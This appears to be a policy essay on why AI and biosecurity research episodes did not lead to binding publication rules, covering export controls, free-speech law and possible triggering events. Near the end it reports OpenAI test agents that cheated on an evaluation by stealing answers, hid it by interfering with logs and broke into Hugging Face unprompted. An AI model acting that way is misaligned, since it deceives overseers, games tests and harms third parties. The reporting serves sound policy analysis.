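Muthupandiyan and colleagues gave the agents the training data, which for many tools takes the longest to assemble. They conclude that withholding code "does not by itself assure control" of what a tool can do, and they recommend more work on protecting data. The toxin paper in Science restricted both data and code, so ReproBAIT is weaker evidence against restricting both than against withholding code alone. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) concludes more generally that if people can rebuild a private tool from limited public information, restricting access to it may not prevent misuse.

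Company safeguards had some effect in the test by Muthupandiyan and colleagues, where Claude Fable 5 refused the task. But the refusal would only briefly have delayed someone trying to copy the method, because Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 92% on ProteinMPNN when given the full paper.

The scores are already out of date. SecureBio tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, and it scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the ReproBAIT tasks. A score in that range on RFdiffusion3 would be a large advance in a few weeks, unless the agent had again looked up known structures.

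### The government and the release of models in 2026

The strongest restrictions of 2026 applied to general-purpose models and came mainly from worries about cybersecurity. The first came in April, when Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could repair software before attackers had a similar model. On June 9, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two successors, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

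Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may go to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw both models. It acted because of a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic restored the models on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Of all the measures that followed the alarm about AI, this one had the clearest legal force, and it applied to a finished product.

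OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A presidential order that June had also called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reported an analysis that the government had created one in practice.

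That seems to describe the pressure on companies correctly. A developer that has watched the government shut down a competitor's two best models will find it hard to treat the next request as optional. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much pressure companies face, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Bettelheim and Owens describe the system as voluntary consultation and report growing calls for a proper government review of new models.

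### Why a model's release is not the same as publication

The restrictions differ a lot in how much force they have. They are more alike in what they leave a researcher free to publish.

| Restriction | Who is bound | By what authority | May a researcher still publish the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, since May 2025 | Anthropic's staff and users | Company policy | Yes |
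| OpenAI's safeguards for "High" biological capability, since July 2025 | OpenAI's staff and users | Company policy | Yes |
| Screening of DNA orders | Grant holders and, through them, their suppliers | Condition of federal funding, under revision since May 2025 | Yes |
| Viruses left out of Evo 2 | Nobody outside the project | The developers' choice | Yes, and the weights too |
| Restricted data from the 2025 toxin paper | People who receive the data | Agreement with IBBIS, accepted by Science | Yes, without the sensitive data and code |
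| Limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic and its approved users | Company decision | Yes |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic | Export controls | Yes |
| Limited first release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Government request | Yes |
| Government access before release | Companies that take part | Voluntary framework under a presidential order | Yes |

Only the toxin paper involved removing anything from a scientific publication. The export controls had far more legal force, but they applied to a service a company was selling.

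Releasing GPT-2 meant publishing its weights, so OpenAI's decision about the model was also a decision about publication. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, and customers use the models through its computers. When it withdraws a model, customers lose access to a service, but nothing that was public becomes secret. Anthropic can also write about a model that very few people may use. For example, it published its trials of Mythos Preview with biologists but withheld the model from the public.

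US export regulations generally do not cover information that is already public, or fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. The Commerce Department could order Anthropic to stop offering Fable 5, but it would have much less power under the same regulations to restrict a university paper on how such models work.

Controls on release and on publication overlap for open-weight models. Developers release these models by posting the weights, so banning a release would also ban publishing part of a research result. None of the measures in the table imposes such a ban. A government could not undo a release by ordering the developer to withdraw the model, since other people would already have copies.

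A dangerous finding may involve no model or material that anyone could withdraw. When the National Security Agency became worried about code-breaking in December 2026, it asked companies to pause the research itself.

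## Why did none of the three episodes lead to binding publication rules?

There are at least seven plausible reasons why no binding rule followed GPT-2, the toxic molecules or the uplift studies. Several may be true at once. Some apply to all three episodes and others to only one or two.

### Nobody had been hurt

The simplest explanation is that no harm had occurred in any of the three episodes. OpenAI found no case of anyone misusing GPT-2, nobody made the molecules that MegaSyn proposed, and the uplift studies used harmless substitutes for dangerous work. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to restricting AI in the United States, observes that governments have usually adapted to new technology after a catastrophe. One of its examples is the Federal Aviation Administration, which the US created in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over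 the Grand Canyon.

But harm does not reliably get officials' attention. For *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, read 63 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government had listed as strategically important. He counted 274 mentions of focusing events, which he defined more loosely than Birkland did. About 96% concerned matters such as technical advances, the adoption of AI, military rivalry and experts' worries. The rest concerned protests, scandals and disasters, which only ten documents mentioned. Yet 57 of the 63 documents discussed ethics in some form.

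By 2020 the press had covered wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition and self-driving car crashes. These had hurt people, yet the documents barely mention them. Hypothetical harm from GPT-2 was therefore unlikely to attract more notice.

Schiff's study is only indirect evidence about GPT-2, and it ends too early to cover the other two episodes. Under his categories, GPT-2 would probably have counted as a technical advance or an expert concern, so it would belong with the events officials did notice. Most of the documents he studied came from the executive branch, and he did all the classification himself.

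*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million tweets about AI by members of the public with 1,477 by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. Congress tended to follow when the public paid more attention to AI in general or to its economic side, but not when the public paid more attention to ethics. Schiff warns that his method gives only suggestive evidence of cause and effect, but the result suggests that wider alarm about GPT-2 might not have moved Congress either.

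Harm is not always necessary either. Physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission by 1940, five years before the first atomic bomb exploded, and the US advisory board asked for cuts to the bird flu papers without any outbreak. The lack of victims made a rule less likely, but it cannot have been the only obstacle.

### Experts disagreed about the danger

Specialists disagreed in all three episodes, which gave officials an easy reason to wait. With GPT-2, most people could see what the model did but argued about whether it mattered. With the toxic molecules, they argued about whether the chemicals would work. With the uplift studies, they still argue about whether test scores or laboratory trials are the better guide.

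They also lacked agreement on how to handle a dangerous result. Crootof found that only a few of the many new ethical guidelines for AI acknowledged that researchers might sometimes need to limit publication.

Some of this disagreement resulted from researchers' caution, since settling it would have meant making nerve agents or describing an attack. Sceptics can therefore still doubt researchers who act responsibly, and a rule that depends on agreement may not be adopted until someone takes one of those steps.

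Even agreement about the danger might not have produced a publication rule, because some of those willing to act under uncertainty chose measures other than limits on papers. Urbina and Ekins thought the danger from MegaSyn was real, but they published their paper and asked for managed access to models. Anthropic added filters to Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model needed them.

### No institution was in charge

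Companies pay for much AI research and can publish it on their own websites, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Researchers also post preprints, papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. *Preprinting in AI Ethics* notes that researchers may never submit a preprint to a journal. When the Partnership on AI proposed procedures for publishing risky AI research, it pointed out that fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity already had procedures for their own risky work.

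A US agency could not easily impose binding rules on its own. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to have clearly authorised agency decisions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could license AI models or classify AI research. They also doubt that normal rulemaking could keep up with the technology.

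This explanation works best for GPT-2. In the toxic-molecule episode, people with some authority used it. Spiez Laboratory reviewed the manuscript, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed details. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals also had a Pentagon-funded project, so a condition on federal grants might have applied to the company. The explanation fits only some of the uplift studies. Active Site needed an advisory board's permission to publish, but a developer that tests its own model decides for itself what to report.

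Institutions can also acquire authority when they want it. In 2020, the organisers of NeurIPS announced that they might reject papers on ethical grounds, which they had not done before. They could also have listed methods that authors must leave out, but chose not to. According to the legal site Lawfare, the US Commerce Department first used export controls to restrict access to an AI model in June 2026, when it acted against Anthropic. The department can impose such controls by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The lack of authority may therefore partly reflect a lack of will. But NeurIPS could have enforced such a list only at its own conference, which covers only part of the field.

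### Other people could rebuild it

Someone who withholds a result that outsiders can soon reproduce gives up credit and delays its spread only briefly. Two students copied GPT-2 in six months, and von Csefalvay thought a specialist could repeat the MegaSyn exercise in hours. Knowing this, other developers had little reason to commit to withholding their own results.

Even the laboratories that followed OpenAI's example based their limits on what others had already released, which lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone. Crootof reports that AI21 Labs released a text generator with 345 million parameters because versions of GPT-2 and Grover of that size were already available.

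The uplift studies don't fit this pattern, because repeating one only produces another estimate of how much a model helps someone make a bioweapon, and that estimate can't be used as a weapon. Withholding the studies would not have stopped competitors from building models with similar abilities.

Copying is also less certain than it looks afterwards. Connor Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI but ended up with a much weaker model. According to a history of US secrecy that Mark and Scher quote, American scientists withheld a measurement from 1940 suggesting that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Withholding one paper may have affected the German bomb programme because the German scientists made that mistake.

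Easy copying also doesn't explain the lack of a binding rule, only why voluntary restraint fails. A rule that applied to everyone might have worked better, since the students who copied GPT-2 used code that Grover's developers had published. To buy much more time, the rule would have had to cover that code and laboratories abroad. For the MegaSyn exercise, even a universal rule would have come too late, because specialists already knew the idea.

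### There were easier things to control

Governments and companies could act on models, materials and customers instead of papers, as they did with chatbot filters and checks on DNA orders.

This is a good explanation for the uplift studies, which measured what products do for their users, so filters on those products were the direct response. It is a reasonable explanation for the toxic molecules because the Chemical Weapons Convention already covered the compounds, governments already controlled some of the chemicals needed to make them, and the researchers preferred limits on access to software.

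It hardly applies to GPT-2. Producing misleading text requires no special material, and detectors were not accurate enough to use on a large website. There was also no product to restrict separately from the publication.

The availability of other targets helps explain what officials chose once they had decided to act, but it explains less about why others did nothing. The federal framework for screening DNA orders and Anthropic's stricter safeguards came in 2024 and 2025, too late to explain why nobody wrote a publication rule in 2022. Governments can also control both materials and information, as the US does with nuclear weapons.

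### The law protects publication

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars laws that abridge freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government blocks publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War. Lawyers read the case as allowing prior restraint only if publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people.

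Mark and Scher think that a system for classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint" and would have to pass this test. They favour such restrictions, which makes their doubts more persuasive. They argue that a court would want hard evidence, and that nobody had yet demonstrated the kind of destruction that could justify silencing AI researchers. The lack of harm therefore weakens both the political and the legal case for a rule.

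The government has occasionally persuaded a court to block publication. In 1979 a federal court stopped the magazine The Progressive from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

Government policy also favours openness. In 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It states that the results of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires secrecy, agencies are supposed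 to classify the work, and to decide whether to do so before funding it. The directive cites a study chaired by Dale Corson of Cornell University, which found that open scientific communication was only a minor route by which technology reached the Soviet Union.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes the directive as still current. But the directive applies only to federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it did not protect OpenAI's GPT-2 paper and does not protect companies' privately funded trials.

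Export controls contain a broader exemption. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, most unclassified technology and software falls outside the Commerce Department's export rules once anyone can get it without restriction, such as from a library, an open conference or a website. Submitting a manuscript to a journal also counts as publication if the author intends it to become public. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes this exemption as a way of writing First Amendment values into the regulations.

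Researchers who study AI and biological weapons might need more permission to discuss a finding privately than to discuss it after publication. An article on Lawfare warns that even an informal conversation with a foreign colleague about how a model could help weaponise anthrax might require a government licence. Information that is already public can be exempt.

The Biden administration briefly put the weights of some AI models under export control but left out models whose weights were public. The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of publishing weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. The department began to withdraw the whole rule in May 2025.

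These protections are a serious obstacle to a statute, but they only partly explain why no binding rules followed. The First Amendment restrains only the American government, so a journal, a conference or a private foundation can refuse to support dangerous work without violating it. The amendment also does not apply in Britain or Switzerland, where two of the toxic-molecule paper's four authors worked, and neither country adopted a publication rule in response to the paper.

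American law may also be more flexible than people assume. The export exemption already has exceptions, including some encryption software and files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. In a law journal article on export controls, Cremean (2025) argues that courts will uphold agencies' decisions in this area. A Justice Department opinion, *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*, concluded that courts would probably strike down a broad licensing system for technical data, but that a law punishing people after publication could cover much more. Mayer Brown sees the government becoming less tolerant of open research, especially where Chinese institutions are involved.

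Whether the First Amendment protects model weights is a separate dispute. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not the weights, because weights instruct a machine and don't communicate ideas to people. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others warned in a comment to the government, described on Lawfare, that courts might find weights protected too, citing earlier cases that treated computer source code as speech.

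No court has ruled on any of this in the three episodes, because no government tried to stop the papers. The law may have discouraged officials from trying, but there is no public evidence that anyone drafted a rule in response to one of the papers and abandoned it on legal advice.

### Companies had stopped publishing their methods

Since GPT-2, leading AI companies have become more secretive for business reasons. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that companies averaged 40 out of 100 on an index of how much they disclose, well below the previous year's average. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, the leading laboratories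 no longer report how many parameters their models have.

If the most powerful methods never appear in papers, people worried about misuse have less reason to demand a rule against publishing them. This could help explain the lack of rules after the recent uplift studies, since companies now describe what their models can do without explaining how to build them. It cannot explain the response to GPT-2, because openness was still normal in 2019, which is why OpenAI's critics were angry. It also explains little about the AI-designed toxins, because the software and data behind the work were largely public and the researchers withheld details for safety.

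Commercial secrecy also protects the wrong information. Former DeepMind researchers said the company had held back work showing weaknesses in its own models and in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A safety norm would presumably encourage companies to publish some of those findings. A company can also keep its methods secret while selling a dangerous capability to any paying customer.

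The secrecy is far from universal. A 2026 preprint found that Chinese AI firms consistently published more papers than American ones, according to a Science news article quoted by the blog Roughly Daily. Leading Chinese companies also release model weights, which American laboratories mostly keep private. In the United States, the technology entrepreneur Andy Konwinski was encouraging academics to publish more openly in response to the companies' retreat from publishing, The Information reported in June 2026.

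This secrecy could also reverse. Researchers at Zeki, which tracks where AI specialists work, told Fortune that DeepMind's tighter rules may have made it less attractive to research-minded staff. If companies decide they need to publish to recruit people, no norm will stop them. There is no direct evidence that anyone stopped asking for publication rules because companies had become secretive, so this is the most speculative of the seven explanations.

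### Which explanations fit which episodes?

| Explanation | GPT-2 | Toxic molecules | Uplift studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm had occurred | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experts disagreed | Yes, about whether the model mattered | Yes, about whether the molecules would work | Yes, about which tests to trust |
| No institution had authority | Yes | Partly, since a journal and a government laboratory made cuts | Partly, since some studies had outside review |
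| Others could rebuild the result | Yes, in months | Yes, perhaps in hours | No, because the result is a measurement |
| Other things were easier to control | Hardly | Yes, chemicals and access to software | Yes, models and DNA orders |
| Law protects publication | For US government rules only | For US government rules only | For US government rules only |
| Companies had stopped publishing methods | No | Hardly | Partly |

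All three episodes share the lack of harm, the disagreement among experts and the legal protections. The ease of copying applies to GPT-2 and the toxic molecules but not to the uplift studies. The existence of easier targets applies to the two weapons-related episodes but not to GPT-2. Commercial secrecy matters, if at all, mainly for the recent studies.

The lack of harm was probably the most important cause. It made the experts' disagreement harder to resolve, made binding rules harder to justify legally, and gave institutions little reason to claim new powers. But this is a judgement about how the causes fit together, and the three episodes can't prove it.

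None of the three episodes led to a binding rule, so a feature they share may be a cause or a coincidence. For example, all three received press coverage in English, but nobody would suggest that this prevented a rule. Identifying a cause requires comparing them with a similar episode that did lead to a rule.

The episodes were not independent either, and one early choice could have influenced what followed. "Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery", the toxic-molecule paper, based its own proposal on OpenAI's handling of GPT-3. GPT-2 had helped persuade NeurIPS to ask about harmful uses, which may have satisfied some people who would otherwise have wanted something stricter.

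The list may be missing the most important explanation. No one with influence in any of the three episodes proposed a draft rule that named the results researchers must withhold and the penalty for publishing them. Kingdon's theory would predict failure from that alone, regardless of the law or the evidence.

### Was the lack of rules the right outcome?

Asking why no rule appeared can suggest that one should have. Many researchers would say that people in the field considered restraint and correctly concluded that its drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

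Opponents of binding publication rules have a good case in these episodes. A rule inspired by GPT-2 would have restricted a model that produced readable text about half the time. It would have been aimed at spam and fake news, and would probably have done nothing about biology. The toxic-molecule paper reached the White House and the OPCW, which could not have prepared for the problem without knowing about it. The case for publishing is strongest for the uplift studies, because they help officials and companies decide which safeguards a model needs.

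The general argument for openness is that defenders need information more than attackers do, because there are more of them and they have more to protect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that restricting powerful AI models would deprive the public of useful tools without making anyone safer. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) similarly argues that if researchers can't look for weaknesses in encryption, consumers, businesses and the government may be more exposed. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry and independent experts have said much the same.

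Publication rules can also have side effects. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which supports publication norms, acknowledged concerns that these norms could constrain innovation and create a "black market" for AI research. If researchers traded restricted results privately, well-connected people would still get them, but outsiders would be unable to check the work.

Many supporters of openness rely on the experience of computer security, but it may not apply to other fields. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) argues that whether publication helps attackers or defenders depends on the field, particularly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would discover the same thing anyway. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders because the developer can fix it and send every user the fix, but no update can make people immune to a new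 toxin. The 2025 toxin paper in Science was relatively safe to publish because the developers of screening software had a fix ready.

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, uses the history of nuclear weapons, biotechnology and polygraph tests to argue that self-policing by technical experts is never enough. In all three AI episodes, most of the people who decided what to publish had done the research themselves or worked for the company that paid for it. They may have decided correctly, but the public had almost no say.

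Openness still looks like the right choice in these three episodes, most clearly for the uplift studies. It is harder to justify when a paper gives readers a dangerous method that works, that they could not easily have found themselves, and against which there is no defence. GPT-2 was too weak to be such a case, the toxic molecules remain untested, and the uplift studies left out the details an attacker would want.

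## What would an event need in order to trigger binding publication rules?

A shock can push governments to act without leading them to restrict scientific papers. For example, worry about AI and biology led to chatbot filters and checks on DNA orders, but not to a rule on what biologists may publish. A test for future events therefore needs to cover both what makes a crisis lead to lasting rules of any kind and what would direct those rules at publication.

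### What makes a crisis productive?

In 2026 Chatham House compared three past crises to see how an AI crisis might lead to international rules. It concluded that lasting reform is most likely when the problem is clear and hard to deny, and when the harm falls on all the major powers, so that none of them can blame a rival or hope to gain. It also helps if officials already respect experts in the field where the crisis happens, and if there are already institutions that can coordinate a response.

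The financial crisis of 2007–08 met all four conditions. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, and specialists understood how the trouble spread from one bank to the next. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed, so governments could give them more power instead of creating new institutions. Poorer countries had little say in the reforms, which included the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold.

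WannaCry had a more limited effect. In May 2017 this ransomware, which locks a computer's files until the victim pays, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain had recently set up a National Cyber Security Centre with the expertise to coordinate a response, and afterwards the government reorganised how it handles such attacks. Little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction.

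Chatham House treats the response to COVID-19 as the failure to avoid. The event was large enough, with an official death toll above seven million, but governments argued about where the virus came from, the status of experts became a political issue, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

Chatham House used only three cases, which it picked because they differed. Its account includes a counterexample to the shared-harm condition. The attacks of September 11, 2001 struck one country, yet they changed financial monitoring and security cooperation around the world, presumably because that country was the United States. Shared harm is even less necessary for a national law, as the Exxon Valdez spill showed. But a purely national publication rule is weak, because a researcher abroad can publish the same result. Shared harm is therefore probably more important for making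 a publication rule effective than for getting it passed.

Timing matters too. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports on a panel at a Dublin conference of privacy and AI governance professionals, where the moderator, Simon MacDougall, said that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation." He thought public pressure, media coverage and how shocks combine also mattered. The panel discussed three possible shocks: AI-enabled cyberattacks, harm to children, and failures of critical infrastructure such as banking. Any of these might lead to new laws, but a chatbot harming a child seems unlikely to lead to restrictions on research papers.

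### What would direct the response at publication?

Four more conditions seem to matter here, although the evidence for them is only a handful of cases, most of them from outside AI.

People would have to be able to trace the harm, or at least the danger, to a published result. Otherwise officials would have no particular reason to restrict papers rather than a product or a chemical. Tracing harm would often be difficult. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht expects that investigators of a cyberattack or an epidemic might not establish that AI was involved until long after the public had lost interest. Finding the particular paper the AI had drawn on would take even longer, and a chatbot might have learned the same thing from hundreds of papers.

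Binding rules can come before any paper has caused harm. Nobody had built a bomb from a journal article when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, but Congress acted because Hiroshima had shown that the knowledge worked. Tracing a danger to particular papers doesn't guarantee a binding rule. In the bird flu dispute, everyone knew which two papers were at issue, and both still appeared in full.

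The knowledge should also be limited to a few people, because a rule cannot make people forget what they know. In 1946 most of the people who could build an atomic bomb had worked on a single American-led project. Von Csefalvay thought almost everyone in the field already knew the central idea behind the toxic molecules. Still, governments sometimes adopt a rule too late for it to do much. US export rules, for example, cover some gun-making files, although copies have circulated online for years.

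Somebody also has to be able to enforce the rule. In AI, it would have to cover company websites, preprint servers and code-sharing sites as well as journals. Physicists withheld fission papers in 1940 without any penalties to compel them, but they were a small group who feared the same enemy. AI researchers are far more numerous and work for competing companies and countries.

Finally, it helps if a law has already been drafted when the event happens. The bill that became the Oil Pollution Act already existed when the Exxon Valdez ran aground. A draft on AI publication would have to specify which kinds of results authors must withhold, who decides in doubtful cases, who may still read the full version, and what happens to an author who publishes anyway. An order to a single company, such as the one that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, needs much less preparation than a rule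 for a whole field. Such a rule has to work for thousands of people its drafters have never met, including those who need dangerous research to build defences.

Having draft rules ready is the easiest of these conditions to meet in advance, since a few lawyers and scientists could write them now. Limiting knowledge to a few people is becoming the hardest, because coding agents can already rebuild some biological design tools from a paper's abstract.

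### Four hypothetical events

The test gives different results for different kinds of event. Suppose that each of the following happened:

- Somebody poisons people in a large city, and the police find that the recipe came from a published paper on AI protein design.
- Criminals retrain an open-weight model and use it to shut down hospitals in several countries.
- A trial with a thousand beginners finds that AI models make them five times as likely to finish laboratory work relevant to biological weapons.
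- A company's AI finds a way to locate submerged submarines using satellite data that anyone can buy.

| Condition | Poisoning traced to a paper | Hospital attack with an open-weight model | Trial showing strong uplift | Method for finding submarines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear problem | Yes | Yes, if investigators identify the model quickly | Partly, since experts would dispute what it means | Yes, to officials |
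| Harm shared among major powers | Perhaps not | Yes | No harm yet | Yes, but whoever has the method first gains |
| Respected expertise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within armed forces |
| Existing institutions | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, within each country |
| Danger traceable to a published result | Yes | Yes, to the weights | No | Yes, once someone publishes |
| Few holders | No | No | No | Yes, at first |
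| Body able to enforce a rule | Journals and funders | Governments, over developers at home | Governments, over models and DNA orders | Governments, over research they fund |
| Draft rule at hand | Partly | Partly | Yes, but not for papers | Partly |

A poisoning that used a published recipe would make the strongest political case for a rule on papers, because legislators would have to explain why the recipe was public. It would also make a prior restraint easier to defend in American courts. But the recipe would already have spread widely. Journals and funders would most likely require outside review of papers on designing toxins, and deposit of the dangerous details with a body like IBBIS, which already holds the restricted data from the 2025 toxin paper. That would be a binding publication norm in one narrow area. Governments would probably tighten controls on DNA orders and chemicals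 at the same time, and those controls might do more to prevent another attack.

After the attack on hospitals, governments would probably restrict the release of powerful open-weight models. The rule would apply to the weights, and developers could still publish the paper. A partial draft of such a rule exists. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models and AI companies to have a legal duty of care.

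*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Robert Trager of the University of Oxford also expects governments to restrict open models, but with a condition: "Disarming people creates an obligation to defend them." Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, relied on an open model for defence in July 2026, after OpenAI's test agents broke into it. Leading American models refused to help analyse the attack, because examining malicious code looks much like writing it, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers. Andrew Lohn of CSET concluded that the United States should support competitive open models of its own. A ban on American releases would take such tools from defenders without binding Chinese developers, and criminals would keep the copies they had.

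The uplift trial would probably lead to rules on models and materials. Its finding would be about a product, so officials could require stronger safeguards or screening of DNA orders. Restricting the paper would hide the evidence for those rules. Experts might still disagree about how urgent the danger was, as they do about the existing studies. At most, a government or funder might require later studies to leave out operational details, which researchers already do voluntarily.

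Of the four, only the submarine method makes publication the obvious thing to restrict. Several nuclear powers rely on submarines being hard to find, and publishing the method would itself do the damage. Officials might learn of it before the public did, in which case it would not be a focusing event in Birkland's sense. It could still lead to restrictions, because a government can keep a secret without public pressure to do so, and may prefer that nobody knows the secret exists.

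If a defence agency had paid for the work, the agency could classify it. A private company that had funded the work itself would be harder to control. Officials would probably start with a request, then look for a way to require prepublication review in that field. They might also restrict sales of the satellite data, which would avoid a fight over free speech but would not stop foreign suppliers. Shared danger could even make an international rule harder to reach, because the first country to have the method would want to use it.

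### Should anyone rely on a shock?

People who work on AI risk often talk about a "warning shot", an incident serious enough to reveal a larger danger but not itself a catastrophe. Some experts told Kahn and Forlini that policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 accident at a Pennsylvania nuclear power station. The reasoning is that governments have dismissed predictions about AI as hypothetical but would find an actual incident much harder to dismiss.

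Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think it is wishful to rely on an event to bring about binding rules, and compare it to waiting for the cavalry. People interpret an incident using what they already believe, so the same incident can look like a machine out of control, a careless company, or a bug that an engineer has since fixed. If hardly anyone was hurt, sceptics can cite that as evidence that the danger was small. On this view, campaigners have to persuade people before the event, and it will help them only as much as they have prepared for it.

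The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Kingdon's theory also requires a great deal of work before the window opens. They differ mainly over what work to do. Someone who expects a window would draft rules and build contacts in government, whereas the critics would work on public opinion. For a rule on publication, the drafting seems more neglected, since plenty of people have already heard that AI might help make weapons.

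Leicht is more pessimistic about shocks. He thinks near-misses rarely make national headlines, and that even a successful alarm can produce the wrong rule. His example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its German border in the 1930s. The French were right about the threat, but they prepared for a repeat of the First World War, and in 1940 German motorised forces went around the line through the Ardennes.

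He also thinks the first big shock will matter most, because politicians will take positions then and defend them later. That shock may have little to do with the worst risks. For instance, a fake video of a senior official could cause a stock market panic and lead to years of rules about fake videos.

An event could trigger a rule that restricts the wrong information. If a poisoning were traced to a paper's methods section, journals might require every paper in the field to omit its methods. But if coding agents could rebuild the tool from the abstract, that rule would inconvenience honest readers and barely delay an attacker. Restricting access to the training data would probably be more useful, but less obvious to a frightened committee.

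Leicht's claim that there is only one chance seems too strong. After the Exxon Valdez, further oil spills kept up the pressure for the Oil Pollution Act. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge takes a similar view of AI. He told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face break-in might not lead to regulation by itself, but that it came only months after Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed American officials. Leicht's practical advice is more convincing. He wants policy organisations to establish more quickly whether AI contributed to a disaster, and to ally themselves with groups such as unions, whom politicians would consult if the first shock affected jobs.

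### What happened at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in is the closest thing so far to the warning shot these people were arguing about. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Chris Painter, METR's president, described it to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents to test their hacking ability. Roughly 1,200 of them began using a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face.

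The agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack another company. Painter said they had found ways to cheat and then spent days hiding it, including by trying to interfere with logs. Painter described the break-in as "just an offshoot" of this larger effort.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible. Investigators therefore identified AI's role within days, much faster than Leicht feared. The incident made national news although nobody was physically hurt. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" in August (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, used the same phrase at the hearing and added that "next time, we may not be so lucky."

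Others explained the incident differently, as the cavalry critics would have predicted. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, suspected an ordinary failure of control in OpenAI's testing laboratory. Kahn and Forlini noted that OpenAI's admission was also "a subtle brag" about its models' abilities, similar to what critics said about GPT-2.

The incident put AI agents on Congress's agenda. Within days, a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, a Democratic and a Republican representative introduced a bill to set security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026),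 a coalition of campaign groups cited the summer's incidents and asked the Senate for binding safety standards and independent audits.

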